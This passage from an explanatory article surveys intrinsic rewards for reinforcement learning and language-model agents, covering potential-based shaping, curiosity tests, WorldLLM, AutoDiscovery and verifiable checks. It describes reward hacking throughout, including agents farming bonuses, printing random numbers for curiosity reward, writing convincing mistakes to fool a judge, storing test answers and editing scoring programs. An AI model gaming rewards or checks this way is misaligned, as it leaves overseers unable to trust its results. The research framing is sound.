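For example, suppose an agent can pull any of 100 levers, one of which gives 10 points, with γ = 0.9 and a potential equal to the number of different levers tried. After 99 levers, trying the last one gets a bonus of −9, while repeating an old one gets −9.9. Once the agent has tried them all, every pull gets a bonus of −10, so the right lever still gives 10 points more than any other. In the experiment, agents with this bonus tried more levers than agents without it and learned to pull the right one every time. Agents with an entropy bonus kept switching between the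 right lever and others.

Lidayan and colleagues also tested three bonuses in the hill-climbing task *Mountain Car*, where the car starts in a valley:

| Bonus based on | Result |
|---|---|
| Distance from the bottom of the valley | Car avoids the goal to keep collecting the bonus |
| The same distance, as a potential | No reward hacking, but no faster learning |
| Greatest distance so far, as a potential | No reward hacking, and faster learning |

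If the potential is the car's distance, the agent loses reward whenever the car rolls back, even though it has to roll back to build up speed. Using the record distance avoids this penalty because the record never falls. The same property limits manipulation of competence rewards that count only gains above a previous best.

They suggest a similar conversion for curiosity. One potential function would be the error of a fixed model at the current state, and the other would be the best accuracy so far of a learning model on a fixed set of test observations. Watching static can't keep raising that accuracy, so a noisy TV would stop producing reward. The designer would have to choose test observations that represent what the agent should learn, and refresh them between episodes as the agent explores.

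### What the guarantee leaves out

Potential-based shaping preserves which policies are best under a task reward, so it can't replace that reward. If the task reward is always zero, every policy is equally good and stays so after the bonus is added. An agent with only a curiosity bonus of this kind would have no reason to prefer one policy over another.

The guarantee doesn't make the bonus useful either, since a potential of zero everywhere satisfies the theorem but adds nothing to the reward. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that shaping with a state potential produces the same updates as giving the agent different initial estimates of its actions' values. The potential therefore acts as a first guess at those values, and a bad guess can send the agent in the wrong direction until learning corrects it.

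Shaping may have no effect on a language model trained with GRPO. If there is no discounting and the potential is zero at the end of each answer, the bonuses for an answer's tokens add up to −Φ(question). This sum is the same for every answer in the group, so it cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Shaping could make a difference only if the training method gave credit to separate steps within an answer.

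### Predicting the world instead of scoring the text

An agent without a task reward needs some other safeguard. Amayuelas and colleagues argue that a curious agent has to predict how its environment will respond to its actions, improve those predictions from what it observes, choose actions for what it expects to learn, and keep what it has learned after the observations leave its context window (the text it can take into account at once). An agent with open-ended curiosity would also choose what to investigate.

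The perplexity bonus in *CDE* measures the model's own text, so by this standard it isn't curiosity. Amayuelas and colleagues make the same criticism of measures of diversity in a model's research ideas. They accept that varied text can broaden a search or help a model escape a poor solution, but a model can produce it without finding out anything about the world.

They illustrate the difference with two agents studying a new material. The first generates many hypotheses and tests them in arbitrary order. Only the second chooses its actions in order to learn. It keeps several competing hypotheses, works out what each predicts for every possible experiment, and runs the experiment that will best tell them apart.

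This dispute is partly about a word, and it doesn't cast doubt on the accuracy gains in *CDE*. But the choice of what to predict affects how a model can game the reward. A model can always write improbable text, but it can't directly control whether a program will pass its tests. It can still seek out noise, for example by running a command that prints random numbers. The requirements set by Amayuelas and colleagues don't fully exclude this, because they allow prediction error to guide action, alongside information gain and learning progress. Rewarding learning progress instead of prediction error would help.

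They propose four tests that don't require looking inside the agent:

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| Predict the environment | The agent predicts the result of an action, and researchers compare this with what happens |
| Learn from interaction | After a set of observations, its errors on other responses fall more than those of an agent that didn't see them |
| Act to learn | Between actions of similar value for the task, it prefers the more informative one, but not after researchers remove the intrinsic reward |
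| Keep what it learned | Its accuracy survives clearing the context, but not clearing its stored memory as well |

The second test should expose an agent that earns its reward by printing random numbers, because its predictions of anything else wouldn't improve. An agent that passes all four tests behaves as required, but passing doesn't show how it makes its predictions.

### Do language models already learn this way?

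Amayuelas and colleagues largely agree that language models already learn from their context, since the models' predictions improve as observations accumulate. They accept that this can meet their first two requirements. But such a model doesn't normally choose its actions to improve its predictions, and it loses the improvement when the observations leave its context. Systems that store notes or reusable code avoid that loss, but in the examples they discuss, nothing scores the system's predictions about the environment. The stored material changes how the agent performs a task but doesn't give it a reason to investigate.

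Amayuelas and colleagues argue that interacting with an environment, as tool-using agents do, isn't enough. They cite research by Engländer and colleagues in which agents came across useful information but failed to act on it. This is evidence about particular agents, and later ones may do better.

Reinforcement learning usually changes a model's weights between episodes, too late to help the agent decide what to try next in the current one. This delay matters more for an agent in use than for the training rewards discussed so far, which are meant to shape behaviour over many episodes.

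### WorldLLM

Amayuelas and colleagues consider *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) an example that meets their first four requirements. In WorldLLM, a language model predicts what will happen next in a text-based game, using a list of hypotheses in its prompt. Another copy of the model proposes changes to the list. A small neural network plays the game and learns from rewards it earns for finding events that the current hypotheses predict badly. The language model's weights never change, so everything it learns about the game is in the list.

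The system always accepts a new list that makes the latest observations more probable. It sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. For instance, if the logarithm of the probability falls by 1, the system accepts the list 37% of the time.

In the game, water makes seeds grow, one grown plant feeds a small herbivore and two feed a big one. Levy and colleagues compared several ways of choosing actions. In the table, 0 means that the hypotheses didn't improve the model's predictions and 1 means that its predictions were perfect, averaged over training:

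| Player | Growing a plant | Growing a small herbivore | Growing a big herbivore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for prediction error | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Rewarded for learning progress | −0.07 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Learning progress, averaged by type of event | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Script that matches the test events | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Prediction error did best of the three intrinsic rewards, and learning progress did worse than random actions. Progress measured on a single event was too noisy, and the player rewarded for it mostly walked around. Averaging progress over six types of event helped, but the researchers had to define the types by hand.

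Prediction error succeeded partly because of how the game describes events. Feeding a big herbivore takes a longer description than walking up to one, and longer descriptions are less probable. The reward was therefore higher for complex events from the start. Levy and colleagues don't expect rewards to line up with complexity this way in more complex environments. A surface feature such as description length can affect a reward for predicting the world too, although here the effect was helpful.

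The hypotheses were less useful than these scores suggest, partly because they made every possible outcome more probable, including the wrong ones. Levy and colleagues checked how often the correct next state was among the model's three most likely predictions. With hypotheses from the player rewarded for prediction error, this happened for 74% of plants, 2% of small herbivores and 29% of big ones, compared with 0% for all three without hypotheses. The test had only 12 plant events, 6 small-herbivore events and 3 big-herbivore events.

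When the researchers changed the wording of the game's descriptions, all three figures fell to 0%. The hypotheses often contained copied examples rather than general rules. Fine-tuning the model on the same observations gave perfect results with the original wording and 7%, 21% and 67% with the new wording. The system could therefore predict the environment without learning the rules behind it.

### AutoDiscovery

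Amayuelas and colleagues describe *AutoDiscovery* as a system that looks for surprising findings in real datasets. A language model assigns a probability to a hypothesis, the system runs an experiment on the data, and the model assigns a probability again. The change, called Bayesian surprise, is the reward that guides a tree search through variations of promising hypotheses. If surprise is measured as the KL divergence used for information gain, a rise from 50% to 90% gives a reward of about 0.53 bits.

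The data come from outside the model, so it can't earn this reward just by writing an unusual hypothesis. But a mistake in the analysis can change a belief as much as a discovery can, and a search for large changes will tend to find such mistakes. The model also reports both beliefs itself, but it doesn't learn to exaggerate the change because the results go into the search tree and not into its weights. If developers trained the model on the same reward, it could learn to understate its first belief.

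*AutoDiscovery* comes closer than *WorldLLM* to choosing its own questions, because nobody gives it a research goal. People still supply the datasets.

### Outside checks as an anchor

A verifiable reward gives training a signal that doesn't change with the model's confidence. It can also set a cap on an intrinsic bonus, as in *CDE*. An agent rewarded by an outside score gains nothing by inflating its own grades.

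An outside check can use ordinary text instead of an answer key. A paper by He and colleagues describes methods that do this. In one, called RLP, a model reasons before predicting the next word of a document, and its reward is how much the reasoning improves the prediction. Like a confidence reward, this reward is calculated from the model's own probabilities, but they are probabilities for words that someone else wrote. The designer still has to make sure that the model can't raise its reward by getting worse at predicting without reasoning.

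Other methods use problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find, such as factoring a large number, where anyone can check the factors by multiplying them. In a study by He and colleagues, the reward came from self-verification, meaning the model's own checks. They report that performance kept improving without the collapse they had seen with intrinsic rewards, but call the evidence preliminary. The result probably depends on checking being much easier than solving. In Zhou's experiment with school mathematics, where the judge didn't have to work out its own answer, the model learned to write more convincing mistakes.

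Outside checks have gaps as well. If the tests for a sorting program use only three lists, a program that just stores the sorted versions of those three lists will pass. The answer check in Chen and colleagues' diversity experiment also missed the padding. More tests can close known gaps, but many tasks, such as writing a good story, have no complete check.

An agent may also be able to exploit gaps in the scoring rules if it learns them, or change its score directly if it can edit the scoring program. Keeping the program and its hidden tests on a separate machine makes both harder, provided the agent can't break into that machine.

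Potential-based shaping can't repair a faulty check. Forbes and colleagues designed their 2024 method mainly for tasks with a precisely known reward. If a test suite accepts stored answers, storing them is one of the best policies for that reward, and shaping preserves it along with the other best policies.
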